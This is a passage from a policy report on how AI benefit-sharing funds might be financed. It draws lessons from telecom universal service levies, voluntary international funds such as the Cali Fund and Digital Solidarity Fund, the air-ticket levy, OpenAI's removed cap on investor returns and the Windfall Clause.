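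Some governments have tried to tie the contribution rate to the fund's past performance. Ethiopia planned to reduce companies' charges in proportion if the fund failed to pay out more than 75 per cent of what it collected over two consecutive years. This would stop an idle fund from growing indefinitely, but it would also mean that companies benefit when projects stall.

### A formula with a shrinking base

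The United States recalculates its rate, called the contribution factor, every three months. To set it, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, divides the expected cost of its universal service programmes by the revenue that companies expect from interstate and international calls.

*FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (tlp.law, 2026) reports that companies expected to collect $7.22 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that the programmes needed about $2.0 billion, or 28 per cent of that amount. But companies add the charge to their customers' bills and then report that money as revenue, so the FCC subtracts the $2.0 billion to avoid charging a fee on the fee. It takes off another 1 per cent for contributions it expects never to receive. That leaves a base of $5.17 billion and a factor of 38.8 per cent, so a customer who buys $100 of long-distance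 service pays up to $38.80 on top.

This is a needs-based formula in official use, and it has run into trouble because its base keeps shrinking. *USForward* (Mattey, 2021), a report published by a trade association, put assessable revenue at $79.9 billion in 2001 and $29.6 billion in 2021. Over the same period, the contribution factor rose from 6.9 to 33.4 per cent. It reached 42.0 per cent for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC, 2026), the non-profit corporation that runs the fund. It will rise to a record 48.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, according to Neenan (2026).

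The contribution factor has risen mainly because the fee applies to voice calls but not to internet access, where Americans now spend their money. The fund pays out about $8 billion a year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) found that this total had stayed fairly stable since 2016 while the factor roughly doubled. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) calls it a misconception that the communications industry's revenue has shrunk, since the industry still earns the money from services outside the base.

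Companies that sell calls and data together also have to divide each bill between the two, and a higher factor gives them a stronger reason to count as little as possible as calls. When revenue falls, the formula raises the factor by a larger percentage. Expected revenue fell by about 4 per cent between the third and fourth quarters of 2026, to $6.91 billion. With spending unchanged, that alone would have pushed the factor from 38.8 to about 41 per cent.

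With a fixed-rate levy of the African kind, a shrinking base reduces the fund's income instead of raising the rate. In a letter to a senator (FCC 2024), Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, defended the American approach, arguing that a cap on the factor would force cuts to programmes whenever demand exceeded what the cap could raise. The choice is between unpredictable charges for companies and unpredictable funding for the people the fund serves.

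### Who bears the levy

Companies often pass the cost of their contributions on to their customers. About 82 per cent of American contributors do this, according to Rosenworcel's letter, and households ultimately pay about 40 per cent of all contributions, with businesses paying the rest. Okeleke's team believes that African operators usually pass the cost on too.

Competing operators can easily pass a revenue charge on to customers if they all owe the same percentage, because they can all raise prices without losing customers to one another. A charge on profit is harder to pass on, because the price that earns a company the most before the charge also earns it the most afterwards. Matheson and Petit, economists at the International Monetary Fund, therefore prefer taxes on telecom companies' profits, or on their economic rents, the profits beyond what a company needs to stay in business.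 They concede that such taxes are hard to administer. A government that cannot manage them may have to tax services instead, which raises prices and leaves fewer people connected.

A universal service levy can work against its own purpose because it raises the price of phone service for everyone, including people who can barely afford it, to pay for extending service to others. The harm depends on the rate and on how the fund uses the money. If the fund leaves the money unspent, customers pay more and get no benefit.

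### Getting the money in

A fifth of the African funds that Okeleke's team surveyed had failed to collect their levy in at least one year since they began. Some governments were rewriting the rules or had not set up enforcement. Elsewhere, companies had gone to court over the rate, or local authorities could not pay their legally required share.

Authorities that do collect contributions depend on what companies report. Russian operators must pay 2 per cent of their revenue from telecom services into a universal service reserve. The country's Audit Chamber examined the reserve for 2023 to 2025 and found that about half of operators had reported less revenue to the digital ministry than to the tax authority. Telecompaper's *Russian audit finds telecom operators under-reporting revenue to universal service fund* reports this, citing the Russian outlet RBK, and adds that the ministry does not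 check the companies' calculations. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a tax return can include sales that the levy does not cover. But the government could have checked, because the tax authority already held the figures it needed.

Collection is more elaborate in the United States. Companies forecast their revenue each quarter and report the actual figures once a year. A company that forecast too low pays the shortfall at the average of the year's two highest factors, while one that forecast too high gets its refund at the average of the two lowest. This gap removes any reason to guess low and pay later. USAC's *Contribution Factors* and later notices give the four factors for 2026 as 37.6, 37.0, 38.8 and 42.0 per cent. At those rates, a forecast $1 million too low would cost about $404,000, and one $1 million too high would bring a refund of about $373,000. Both figures ignore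 the discount that keeps companies from paying a fee on the fee.

USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that 3,191 companies filed on time and 199 did not, so USAC estimated the missing companies' revenue from their earlier filings. The yearly correction compares a company's forecasts with its own later report, so it would not catch a company that understated both. This is the weakness the Russian auditors exposed by using tax records.

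An AI levy would also depend on self-reporting, and companies would know far more than the collector about how much of their business is AI. Where the law allows it, giving the fund's administrator access to tax filings and charging more for late corrections would be an inexpensive remedy.

### Online and AI companies

Telecom companies have long argued that online businesses should help pay for the networks they profit from. Botswana, Kenya and Tanzania already collect from businesses outside telecom, such as broadcasters, couriers and licensed providers of online content, often at a lower rate than telecom companies pay. Nearly three in five African fund authorities expect to extend contributions, voluntary or compulsory, to other companies, though Okeleke's team noted that it was unclear how this would work.

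Rosenworcel's letter estimated what a wider base would do to the American fund. Her figures assume that spending stays the same.

| Who pays | Assessable revenue | Contribution factor | Average monthly charge on household phone and broadband bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current contributors, early 2024 | About $33 billion | 34.6% | About $2.00 |
| Add household broadband | About $250 billion | 3.3% | About $4.00 |
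| Add digital advertising | About $250 billion | 3.3% | About $0.30 |
| Add online companies in general | About $2.3 trillion | 0.4% | Less than $0.03 |

Adding broadband or digital advertising would widen the base by the same amount and cut the factor equally. But adding broadband would double the household charge, while adding advertising would cut it by more than four fifths, because households pay for broadband directly and the FCC expected advertising companies to pass on less of the cost. The bottom row shows the lowest household charge, which leaves out any rise in the price of streaming or online games.

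A bill before Congress would require contributions from broadband companies and "edge providers", companies that sell content or services over the internet. Edge providers object that they already invest in networks and that the FCC has no authority over them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the debate has spread to cloud companies and may reach data centre operators. AI companies rent or run cloud services and data centres, so they could have to contribute even if no law mentions AI.

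Some telecom companies instead want large platforms to pay a fee for the traffic they send. *Reforming Contributions to Universal Service* (2023), by the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, argues that such fees would mostly benefit the biggest telecom operators and could make the internet more expensive for users. These objections to charging by traffic and paying operators directly do not apply to a percentage of revenue paid into a public fund.

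Other American plans would charge AI companies for different purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Technology firms would contribute to Senator Mark Kelly's proposed "AI Horizon Fund", which would support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Kelly's proposal is more like a universal service fund than Sanders's is. Virginia's legislators have gone further and approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use.

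### What to charge an AI company

Each candidate base has a different weakness, and the telecom record bears on several of them.

Revenue is the easiest to observe, because both the customer and the seller have an invoice for each sale. It is harder to decide which revenue comes from AI. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price from $20 to $25 a month. It can attribute the full $5 to AI, or much less, or nothing if it says the increase covers inflation. American phone companies divide their revenue in a similar way every quarter, and the share they assign to the service subject to the charge has fallen for years. A levy on all of a large company's revenue avoids this problem, but it also charges AI companies on their sales of phones and advertisements.

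A levy on revenue can also charge the same money twice. A small company might buy $90 of access to a large model and resell it inside a product for $100. At 2 per cent, it would owe $2 out of a margin of $10, after its supplier had already paid the levy on the $90. A possible fix, based on the telecom exclusion for interconnection fees, is to let a company deduct what it pays other contributors from the revenue subject to the levy.

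Profit comes closest to what benefit sharing aims to share, because it measures the gains a company keeps. Faivre and Cen list taxes on profits above a threshold as a natural choice for redistribution. But profit depends on costs, and a company has a lot of control over where and when it records them. A subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the model and charge the rest of the group a fee for using it, so that most of the profit appears there. Unlike the Windfall Clause, a tax collected by one country could not bind the whole corporate group. Governments have already faced this problem with online platforms. According to ITU (2025), many countries have introduced digital service taxes on gross receipts to make up for perceived gaps in taxes on company income.

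A charge on compute, the processing that chips perform, can raise money before a company has sold anything, because training a model takes a great deal of it. Faivre and Cen point out that a sales tax on rented computing would reach both training and everyday use, but that large companies could escape it by building their own data centres. A charge on all computing, rented or owned, would prevent this. It would have to be a fixed amount per unit, since a company that uses its own machines pays no rental price on which to base a percentage. Chips improve quickly, so a charge per hour of chip time would soon cover much more computing than lawmakers intended. Electricity is simpler to measure because utilities already meter it, but metering does not separate AI from other computing, and a company can move the work to another country.

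Tokens track the use of AI more closely than the other bases. But a token charge on purchased AI services would miss training and encourage customers to run models themselves. Faivre and Cen think few companies outside the AI business would pay to do this if the rate were low. The American experience suggests that the base could also shrink over time. Lawmakers defined the telecom base around voice calls, the service that mattered in the 1990s, and customers then moved to other services. If AI companies started charging by the finished task, or people ran capable models on their own computers, the base for a levy on billed tokens would shrink in the same way.

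### Revenue now or profit later

If benefit sharing is urgent, the choice between basing the contribution on revenue or on profit is largely a question of timing. A hypothetical company shows how much revenue and profit can differ. It spends heavily on research and computing while it grows, and deducts all its spending in the year it occurs. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Profit or loss | Levy of 2% of revenue |
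|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | −40 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 |

The revenue levy raises $5 billion over the five years. A charge on profit raises nothing until year 5, or until year 7 if the company can set its earlier losses of $90 billion against later profits and continues to make a profit of $40 billion a year. Under the Windfall Clause's schedule the company would owe nothing even then, because its profit is a third of the $120 billion at which payments begin. Accounting rules that spread the cost of a data centre over its working life would make profits appear earlier, so a profit-based scheme should use accounting profit and not allow the more generous deductions found in some tax laws.

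It is fair to say that a profit threshold collects nothing early on from a company that does little except AI. It would collect something from a large company with other businesses, such as Apple, but raising $1 billion a year under the schedule would take about eight companies with Apple's profit, and no such company has signed.

Whether the delay matters depends on what the money is for. Faivre and Cen note that when a company replaces workers with AI, the government loses payroll taxes, often the same taxes that pay for workers' pensions and health care. That loss begins when companies adopt AI, even if the company selling it makes no profit. Countries that lack electricity and specialists also need help before AI spreads. If the aim is only to share an enormous windfall, there is nothing to share while the AI company is losing money.

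The main argument against an early levy is that it would slow useful growth. A company with no profits has to pay the levy by charging customers more or by using investors' money that it would otherwise spend on better products. Faivre and Cen list slower innovation and productivity growth among the main reasons against taxing AI, along with the risk that companies move to lower-tax countries. Matheson and Petit expected taxes on phone services to reduce the number of people connected, and a charge on AI services could likewise price out the people a fund is meant to help.

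The strength of this argument depends on the rate, which the needs-based formula gives. Raising the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the UN fund over three years would take $1 billion a year. That is 1 per cent of assessable revenue if the revenue is $100 billion, or 0.2 per cent if it is $500 billion. A charge of that size would add little to the price of an AI service. Replacing a large part of a country's payroll taxes would require a far higher rate, at which the worry about growth becomes serious.

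A scheme could also combine the two bases. Companies would pay a small percentage of revenue from the start, with an exemption for small firms like the one the American fund grants, and could later subtract those payments from whatever they owed on a windfall. A company that became enormously profitable would then pay no more in total than under the Windfall Clause alone, and one that never did would still have contributed. Faivre and Cen warn that any exemption gives companies a reason to restructure to stay below it, so the rule would have to count a corporate group as one company.

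## Voluntary and cross-border contributions

National laws require telecom companies to pay into universal service funds. The Windfall Clause and the UN's global fund for AI would depend on voluntary payments from companies and governments, often for the benefit of people in other countries. Both may fail to raise any money, so unspent balances may never be a problem for them.

Three international schemes offer a test. Two relied on goodwill, and in the third governments collected the money by law.

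| Scheme | Rule | Expected | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Solidarity Fund, 2005–2009 | Public bodies that join make their technology suppliers give 1% of each contract | 1% of the members' technology contracts | About €6 million, nearly all in the first year |
| Cali Fund, since 2025 | Large companies that use genetic data may give 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | $1 billion a year | $1,000 by the end of 2025 |
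| Air-ticket levy for Unitaid, since 2006 | Passengers must pay a fixed sum per ticket, which governments pass on | About €200 million a year from France | Over $2.5 billion from all countries, about $130 million a year |

### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, proposed the Digital Solidarity Fund in 2003, as governments were preparing for a UN conference, the World Summit on the Information Society. The fund was meant to help poor countries obtain computers, phones and training. Many donor countries resisted the idea. According to GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide*, they preferred to keep to the development finance agreements they had already made at Monterrey in Mexico. On the last day of the summit's first meeting, Wade set up the fund without their support, together with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the head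 of the province of Turin.

The fund was supposed to get its income from a clause in public contracts. ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund* describes how this worked in Geneva, which adopted the clause in January 2005. The city included it in every call for bids on computer equipment and services, and the winning supplier had to give the fund 1 per cent of the contract's value out of its profit margin. A supplier with a 10 per cent margin on a €2 million contract would earn €200,000 and give €20,000 of that to the fund. But all the bidders faced the same clause and could add the cost to their prices, so the city would probably have paid much of it.

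The launch in March 2005 brought in gifts, typically about €300,000 from a country or region. Inter Press Service reported that by the summit's second meeting, in Tunis that November, the fund had €5.5 million from 22 members, only nine of them countries. In April 2009 a board member, Daniel Pimienta, put the total at about €6 million. If both figures are right, the contract clause and all new gifts added about half a million euros in more than three years. Even if the clause had raised all of that, it would have applied to only €50 million of contracts. The fund closed later in 2009.

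*Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (Geiger, 2009) is an email exchange containing Pimienta's account and a reply from Charles Geiger, a UN official. Geiger wrote that the founders had made a mistake in setting up a private foundation in Geneva, where staff drew Swiss salaries, and that the fund had spent a lot on publicising the clause without much success. By then Wade and the fund's new president no longer believed in the clause and wanted an organisation based in Africa that ran projects. The members had ordered an audit in January, but three months later nobody seemed to have started it, and the cash was running out.

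High salaries explain where the money went, but the fund had little income because few public bodies adopted the clause. It had plenty of non-financial support. Kapya and Jaston (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*, list the African Union, the European Union and some 150 states among the supporters. WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) welcomed the fund as a mechanism "of a voluntary nature", which committed no government to pay. Donors did have money for similar work. GISWatch reports that the Digital Development Partnership, which the World Bank coordinates, has raised $50 million since 2017, mostly from rich countries' aid budgets.

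Like Geneva's clause, the Windfall Clause is voluntary to adopt but binding once adopted. The Digital Solidarity Fund failed at the adoption stage, even though a city could formally leave its suppliers to pay. An AI company that signed the Windfall Clause would be promising its own money, but the payment is remote and may never fall due, whereas a Geneva supplier owed 1 per cent on its next contract. Before a windfall arrives, an empty account would be little evidence of whether the Windfall Clause works. The better measure is how many of the leading AI companies have signed, and none is publicly known to have done so.

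### A fund with $997

Companies use digital sequence information, meaning database records of the genetic code of plants, animals and microbes, to develop medicines, seeds and cosmetics. The countries where the organisms live often receive nothing. In 2024 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, agreed that large companies using such data should pay into a common fund, the Cali Fund, but left payment voluntary. They suggested a contribution of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue.

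Raising the hoped-for $1 billion at 0.1 per cent would take $1 trillion of revenue, and drug companies alone sell more than that in a year. Yet the fund held only $997 at the end of 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The only donor, TierraViva AI, had given $1,000, which had earned $7 in interest, and the office had charged a $10 fee. TierraViva AI is a British start-up whose head, Paul Oldham, had worked on the research behind the fund.

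If only one company pays, its costs rise while its rivals use the same data for free. Siva Thambisetty, a legal scholar who helped design the fund, blames governments for relying on companies' goodwill and, in *The problem with 'zombie funds'* (Chase-Lubitz, 2026), criticises them for launching it with "no definition of success". The $1 billion was an ambition, and governments would not automatically have to reconsider the fund's design if contributions fell short.

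Funds that ask governments for money do better, though they often fall short. Chase-Lubitz reports that the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate change in poorer countries, sought at least $300 million in 2025 and received pledges of about $135 million, or 45 per cent. A new fund to keep tropical forests standing sought $25 billion and got about $6.7 billion, or 27 per cent. The Cali Fund got a millionth of what it sought. Chase-Lubitz's article is about underfunded funds, so its examples probably make the general record look worse than it is. The UN's fund for AI would rely mainly on governments and philanthropies, so it is more likely to be partly funded than to get nothing.

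The UN already runs a small voluntary fund in this field, the Digital Cooperation Fund. Among other things, it supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance, for which the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2026) describes a call for voluntary contributions. Donors gave $5.47 million in 2024, according to the office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025), and $1.42 million in 2025. The 2026 edition puts the total since the fund began at $8.58 million. Guterres's target of $3 billion is about 350 times as much. The fund never set out to raise billions, so its income isn't evidence of how much donors would give, but that income varies too much to support a multi-year programme.

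According to IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026), Quintin Chou Lambert of the UN's digital office defended Guterres's idea of small donations from technology platforms at a meeting in New York in December 2025. He argued that the sum would be huge for the fund and imperceptible to the platforms. The Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent was also low. A low rate makes giving cheaper, but a company still needs a reason to give when its rivals do not.

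Another speaker, Matthew McNaughton of Co-Develop, which supports digital public infrastructure, saw little appetite among donor countries for expanding aid. If that is right, the UN needs a plan in case the AI fund raises too little. Guterres would close the fund once it had met its goals, but without enough money it might never meet them. Chase-Lubitz counted 163 inactive funds and 113 active ones in the database of the UN office that holds the Cali Fund's money. A rule to close the AI fund and return its money if it had not raised a set sum by a set date would keep it from lingering in the same way.

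### A levy that crosses borders

The air-ticket levy raised money steadily because passengers had to pay it. France introduced it in July 2006, charging €1 on an economy ticket within Europe and up to €40 on a business-class ticket to another continent. Airlines added the charge to the fare and paid it to the government, which passed money to international health bodies, chiefly Unitaid. As with a telecom levy, all competitors owed the same, so no airline lost customers by paying. Chile, South Korea and other countries introduced their own levies.

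Unitaid has received less than its founders hoped. The table's two figures are not exactly comparable, because France has sent some of the revenue to other health programmes, but Unitaid's average from all countries is well below what France alone expected to raise. This is still an ordinary shortfall compared with the other two schemes. Unitaid also needed only a handful of governments to start, whereas a global tax would have needed a treaty.

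A parliament that reserves a tax for use abroad can later reverse that decision. Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025), which campaigns for international health funding, warned of proposals in France to stop reserving the ticket levy for international aid. The group also presents the levy as additional money from outside the state budget. It is harder to establish that the money is additional, because a government with a levy for health abroad can give less from ordinary taxes.

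A few countries with many AI users could copy this design without the AI companies' consent. A charge of $1 a month on 100 million paid AI subscriptions would raise $1.2 billion a year, a little more than the $1 billion a year the UN fund needs to reach $3 billion in three years. The companies would have to collect the charge, as airlines do, and the governments would have to keep passing the money on.

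### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known promise to share a windfall from AI. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a company under it in 2019 to attract investors, whose returns it capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has since sold new shares at a higher price, so the foundation's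 percentage has probably fallen while its stake has gained value.

Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. Under the old rule, the foundation would have received nothing until investors had taken $1 trillion, and everything after that. Under the new one, it gets 26 per cent from the start. Leaving the warrant aside, the foundation is better off if the company's total value to its owners is below about $1.35 trillion and worse off above that. At $5 trillion, it would have $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The restructuring gave the foundation a large and fairly certain fortune, but it lost most of what it would have received from an extreme windfall, the case the cap was meant for.

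Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one AI project looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong companies. This is a weak reason to remove the cap, because if competition keeps returns modest, no investor will reach it. Investors object to a cap only if they see some chance of exceeding it. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, had reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

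The foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI, but has set no deadline for spending it. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits, less than 0.2 per cent of that promise. In March 2026 it said that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. One billion dollars is less than 1 per cent of its stake. A foundation that holds shares needs time to sell them and to find good projects, so a slow first year is understandable. But neither the promise nor the first grants guarantee anything to people outside the United States.

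### A promise that somebody else can enforce

The OpenAI cap was an arrangement among the company, its investors and its non-profit, and those parties could agree to replace it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions and then allowed the change. The people who would have shared the windfall had no part in the negotiations, and almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

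The Windfall Clause would instead be a binding contract, signed before the profits exist, and its distributor could sue a company that refused to pay. OpenAI helped fund O'Keefe and colleagues' research, and O'Keefe listed an OpenAI email address on their report.

A contract would be harder to escape than the cap, but the two parties could agree to change it. A company facing an enormous bill could offer the distributor a smaller sum at once, and a distributor short of money might accept. The distributor's directors would therefore have to be independent of the company, and a court or other outside body would have to approve any reduction.

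A company could also dispute the contract itself. Courts in the United States and Britain generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and the distributor gives very little. American courts have often enforced charitable pledges anyway, particularly where a charity had already relied on the money. None of those pledges came near the $250 billion a year that the clause's schedule would require from a company with $2.4 trillion of profit. The distributor would have a stronger case if it clearly took on substantial duties in return for the promise.

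The company that earns the windfall may never have signed the contract. Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers, did not exist when the proposal came out in 2020. Staff who leave a signatory to found a rival are not bound by its commitment, and a signatory might sell its AI business to a company that has not signed. A successor clause could bind the buyer, but binding future competitors would require a law, or a condition that investors or suppliers impose on every AI company.

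A judgment might also be hard to enforce. A company that earned several per cent of gross world product would be very important to the country that hosts it. The host government could change the law to release the company from the contract, or forbid the payment. *The Windfall Clause* counts it as a strength that the clause needs no government action at first, but the host government would at least have to allow a large payment abroad.

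### What host governments stand to lose and gain

Part of the cost would fall on the host government. If the distributor qualified as an American charity, a company with $2.4 trillion of profit could deduct most of its payment from its taxable income. At the federal tax rate of 21 per cent, the US Treasury would lose more than $45 billion a year. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI could reasonably ask why that money was going abroad.

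Security gives governments another reason to refuse. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that governments restrict who may obtain AI because it has military uses. This applies most strongly to chips and advanced models. Money has no military use in itself, but a recipient could spend an American company's donation on Chinese AI systems, or the reverse. A government could also argue that sharing is unnecessary because the market will spread AI anyway. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading chatbots are already available in most countries. This argument is stronger for people with a phone and a good connection than for those in the coverage and usage gaps.

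The moral case for sharing does not depend on what the host country gains. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to a material benefit from technologies that transform the world. One of its five arguments, based on human rights, is that people who cannot otherwise obtain food, health care or education have a claim to a technology if it is the best feasible way to provide these things. The paper concedes that this argument loses its force once basic needs are met, and that it is unclear who has the duty to pay. It also leaves open how to deliver the benefits.

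Governments may contribute more out of self-interest. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a country with leading AI companies could use benefit sharing to win markets for them, or to gain allies that help enforce its export controls. It could also offer benefits to countries that accept common safety rules. If a dangerous AI system built anywhere could harm everyone, paying other countries to follow the rules may be cheaper than trying to force them.

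These motives mostly favour in-kind contributions. Subsidised access to an American model creates customers for an American company, while a cash grant lets the recipient buy from anyone. Access also lets the host country pressure the recipient by threatening to withdraw the service. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing, and Wiaterek and Snoeij compare it to foreign aid used as soft power.

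Recipients would do better to bargain before giving up what the AI companies want. The Cali Fund came too late for this because the genetic data were already in databases that companies could use without paying. Wiaterek and Snoeij see the same pattern in global health, where poorer countries have shared genetic resources for research but usually not received the benefits. Many countries still control something valuable to AI companies. India is OpenAI's second largest market, and African countries supply minerals and data-labelling work. A government could require companies to contribute to a shared fund before they can sell AI in its market. The payment would then be compulsory and would depend much less on the host country's agreement.

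## Why collected money goes unspent

Governments can usually collect a contribution if they make it compulsory. In many countries, telecom companies paid their levies year after year, but most of the money remained unspent in an account.

### How much is unspent

The total of more than $11 billion in GSMA's 2013 survey is for balances at the end of 2010 or 2011. Ladcomm left out countries with no published data, so the total covers only about three dozen of the 64 funds. Brazil and India accounted for $8.6 billion, or about 73 per cent, and all the other funds had roughly $3 billion. The Brazilian and Indian balances came from official accounts, so they are the most reliable part of the estimate, although in both countries the treasury holds the money. Brazil's balance was worth $173 for each of its rural inhabitants.

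African balances are much smaller. The Alliance for Affordable Internet's *Universal Service and Access Funds* (2018), a study with the World Wide Web Foundation and UN Women, estimated that 37 African funds had $408 million unspent and had paid out 54 per cent of what they collected in 2016. Only 23 countries published details of their funds' activities, so the estimate involves some guesswork. In 2023 Okeleke's team put the unspent total at $265 million, more than half of what the 12 authorities that answered the question had collected in five years. Since 37 of the countries surveyed had a fund, the lower figure does not show that balances have fallen. Ten authorities reported having spent everything, but fewer than half of them publish regular reports.

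Many African funds were slow to start paying out money. *Universal Service/Universal Access Fund (USAF) Performance Evaluation* (Edwards and Bowman, 2014) cites a count made for the ITU in 2010. Of the 45 sub-Saharan countries that replied, 25 had a law requiring a fund, 15 had collected money and eight had paid any out.

The Alliance for Affordable Internet estimated in 2021 that at least $7 billion was unspent or had gone to other purposes in Latin American countries whose funds had paid out nothing for five years. Nearly all of this money was Brazil's. The estimate includes money that the Brazilian government had already withdrawn, so it is a poor guide to how much was still available for projects.

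The most recent large balance is India's, which was 949 billion rupees (about $10.6 billion) at the end of November 2025, according to a March 2026 report by a committee of the Parliament of India. In dollars, that is nearly as much as the 2013 estimate for the whole world. India has charged its operators 5 per cent of their adjusted revenue, more than any African country does, and has paid out slightly less than half of the proceeds since 2002.

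### Income by formula, spending by project

Collecting a levy takes one calculation, repeated every quarter or year. To spend the money, staff have to find out which villages lack service, design a project, publish a tender, compare the bids, sign a contract and inspect the work before they pay.

Suppose a new fund collects $100 million a year. Its staff sign no contracts in the first year, $40 million worth in the second, and more each year after that until they reach $100 million a year. The fund pays half of each contract one year after signing and the rest two years after signing. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars.

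| Year | Levy | Contracts signed | Paid out | Disbursement rate | Balance | Balance not promised to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 280 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50% | 330 | 220 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 360 | 220 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 370 | 220 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 370 | 220 |

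Nobody in this example is lazy or corrupt, and from year 7 the disbursement rate is 100 per cent. But the fund still holds $370 million that year and every year after. It owes $150 million of this to builders. The other $220 million is left over from the slow start and isn't committed to any project. To use it up within five years, the staff would have to sign $144 million of contracts a year, 44 per cent more than they have ever signed.

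The balance grows faster if the companies' revenue is rising, because a fixed percentage then brings in more each year. *Revised SADC toolkit on universal access funding and universal service fund implementation* (Edmunson, 2024), an ITU-commissioned guide for southern African regulators, describes a worldwide problem in which mature funds have collected far more than they have the capacity to put out to tender.

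India's accounts show the same pattern over a longer period. The Universal Service Obligation Fund (USOF), as the Indian fund was called until 2024, published its yearly collections and payments in *The State/UT-wise details of funds spent*. The table shows selected years, in billions of rupees.

| Financial year | Collected | Paid out | Disbursement rate | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
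| 2007–08 | 54 | 13 | 24% | 134 |
| 2008–09 | 55 | 85 | 155% | 104 |
| 2012–13 | 67 | 6 | 9% | 279 |
| 2017–18 | 70 | 70 | 100% | 484 |
| 2021–22 | 103 | 83 | 81% | 598 |
| 2022–23 | 127 | 35 | 28% | 691 |
| 2023–24 | 182 | 77 | 42% | 796 |

In 2017–18 the fund paid out practically everything it collected, and the balance did not move. It fell only once in 22 years, in 2008–09, when payments were one and a half times collections. (From 2022–23 the published balances are about 1 billion rupees higher than the yearly sums imply.)

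Unlike the spare $220 million in the example, the Indian balance is already committed to projects. The government has committed 1,692 billion rupees, 1.8 times what the fund has, mostly to BharatNet, a programme to bring broadband to every village. But between April 2024 and November 2025 the fund paid out only about 85 billion rupees a year. At that pace it would take some 20 years to meet its commitments, while the current phase of BharatNet is supposed to last ten.

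### What slows the projects

Some funds could not legally buy what people needed. Of the 64 funds in GSMA's survey, 62 could pay for fixed telephone lines, 26 for wireless networks and 21 for broadband, when most new users in poor countries were buying mobile phones. Brazil's law allowed spending only on fixed telephony. According to the Brazilian Senate, the fund had collected more than 22 billion reais by July 2020 and used about 570,000 of it, for an accessibility programme. Trinidad and Tobago collected money from 2015 but had to widen its rules in 2019 before the first project could start in 2020. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the fund was still not operating when Edmunson reviewed it. The law was vague about where the levies should go, and the government had not settled its own role.

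Funds are often understaffed. Okeleke's team found that many African funds lacked people with the legal, technical and project management skills to run large projects, and that leaders and technical staff left often. Edmunson reports that in Botswana, Eswatini, Malawi, Namibia and Zimbabwe, the regulator's employees run the fund alongside their regulatory work.

Outside experts can make up for only part of this. From 2011 to 2013 the US aid agency USAID paid consultants to help the funds of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. Edwards and Bowman, who evaluated the project, concluded that the consultants delivered everything they had promised in Nigeria, which was studies and recommendations. In Ghana the consultants depended on another organisation to survey the gaps in coverage, and it did not cooperate. In Kenya the project ended before the fund had started work.

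Eswatini's fund manages with few staff by limiting what it takes on. It sets a three-year strategy with yearly plans. When ministers ask for a project that does not fit the plan or the budget, the fund declines it or puts it in the next draft strategy.

Slow approvals hold up projects that staff have already designed. For a time Pakistan had no full-time minister for information technology, so the prime minister headed the fund's board. GSMA's survey reports long delays in the board's decisions. Edmunson blames complicated procurement rules for delayed or stranded projects in Malawi and Zimbabwe. In Namibia, companies' lawsuits stopped the fund from choosing any projects.

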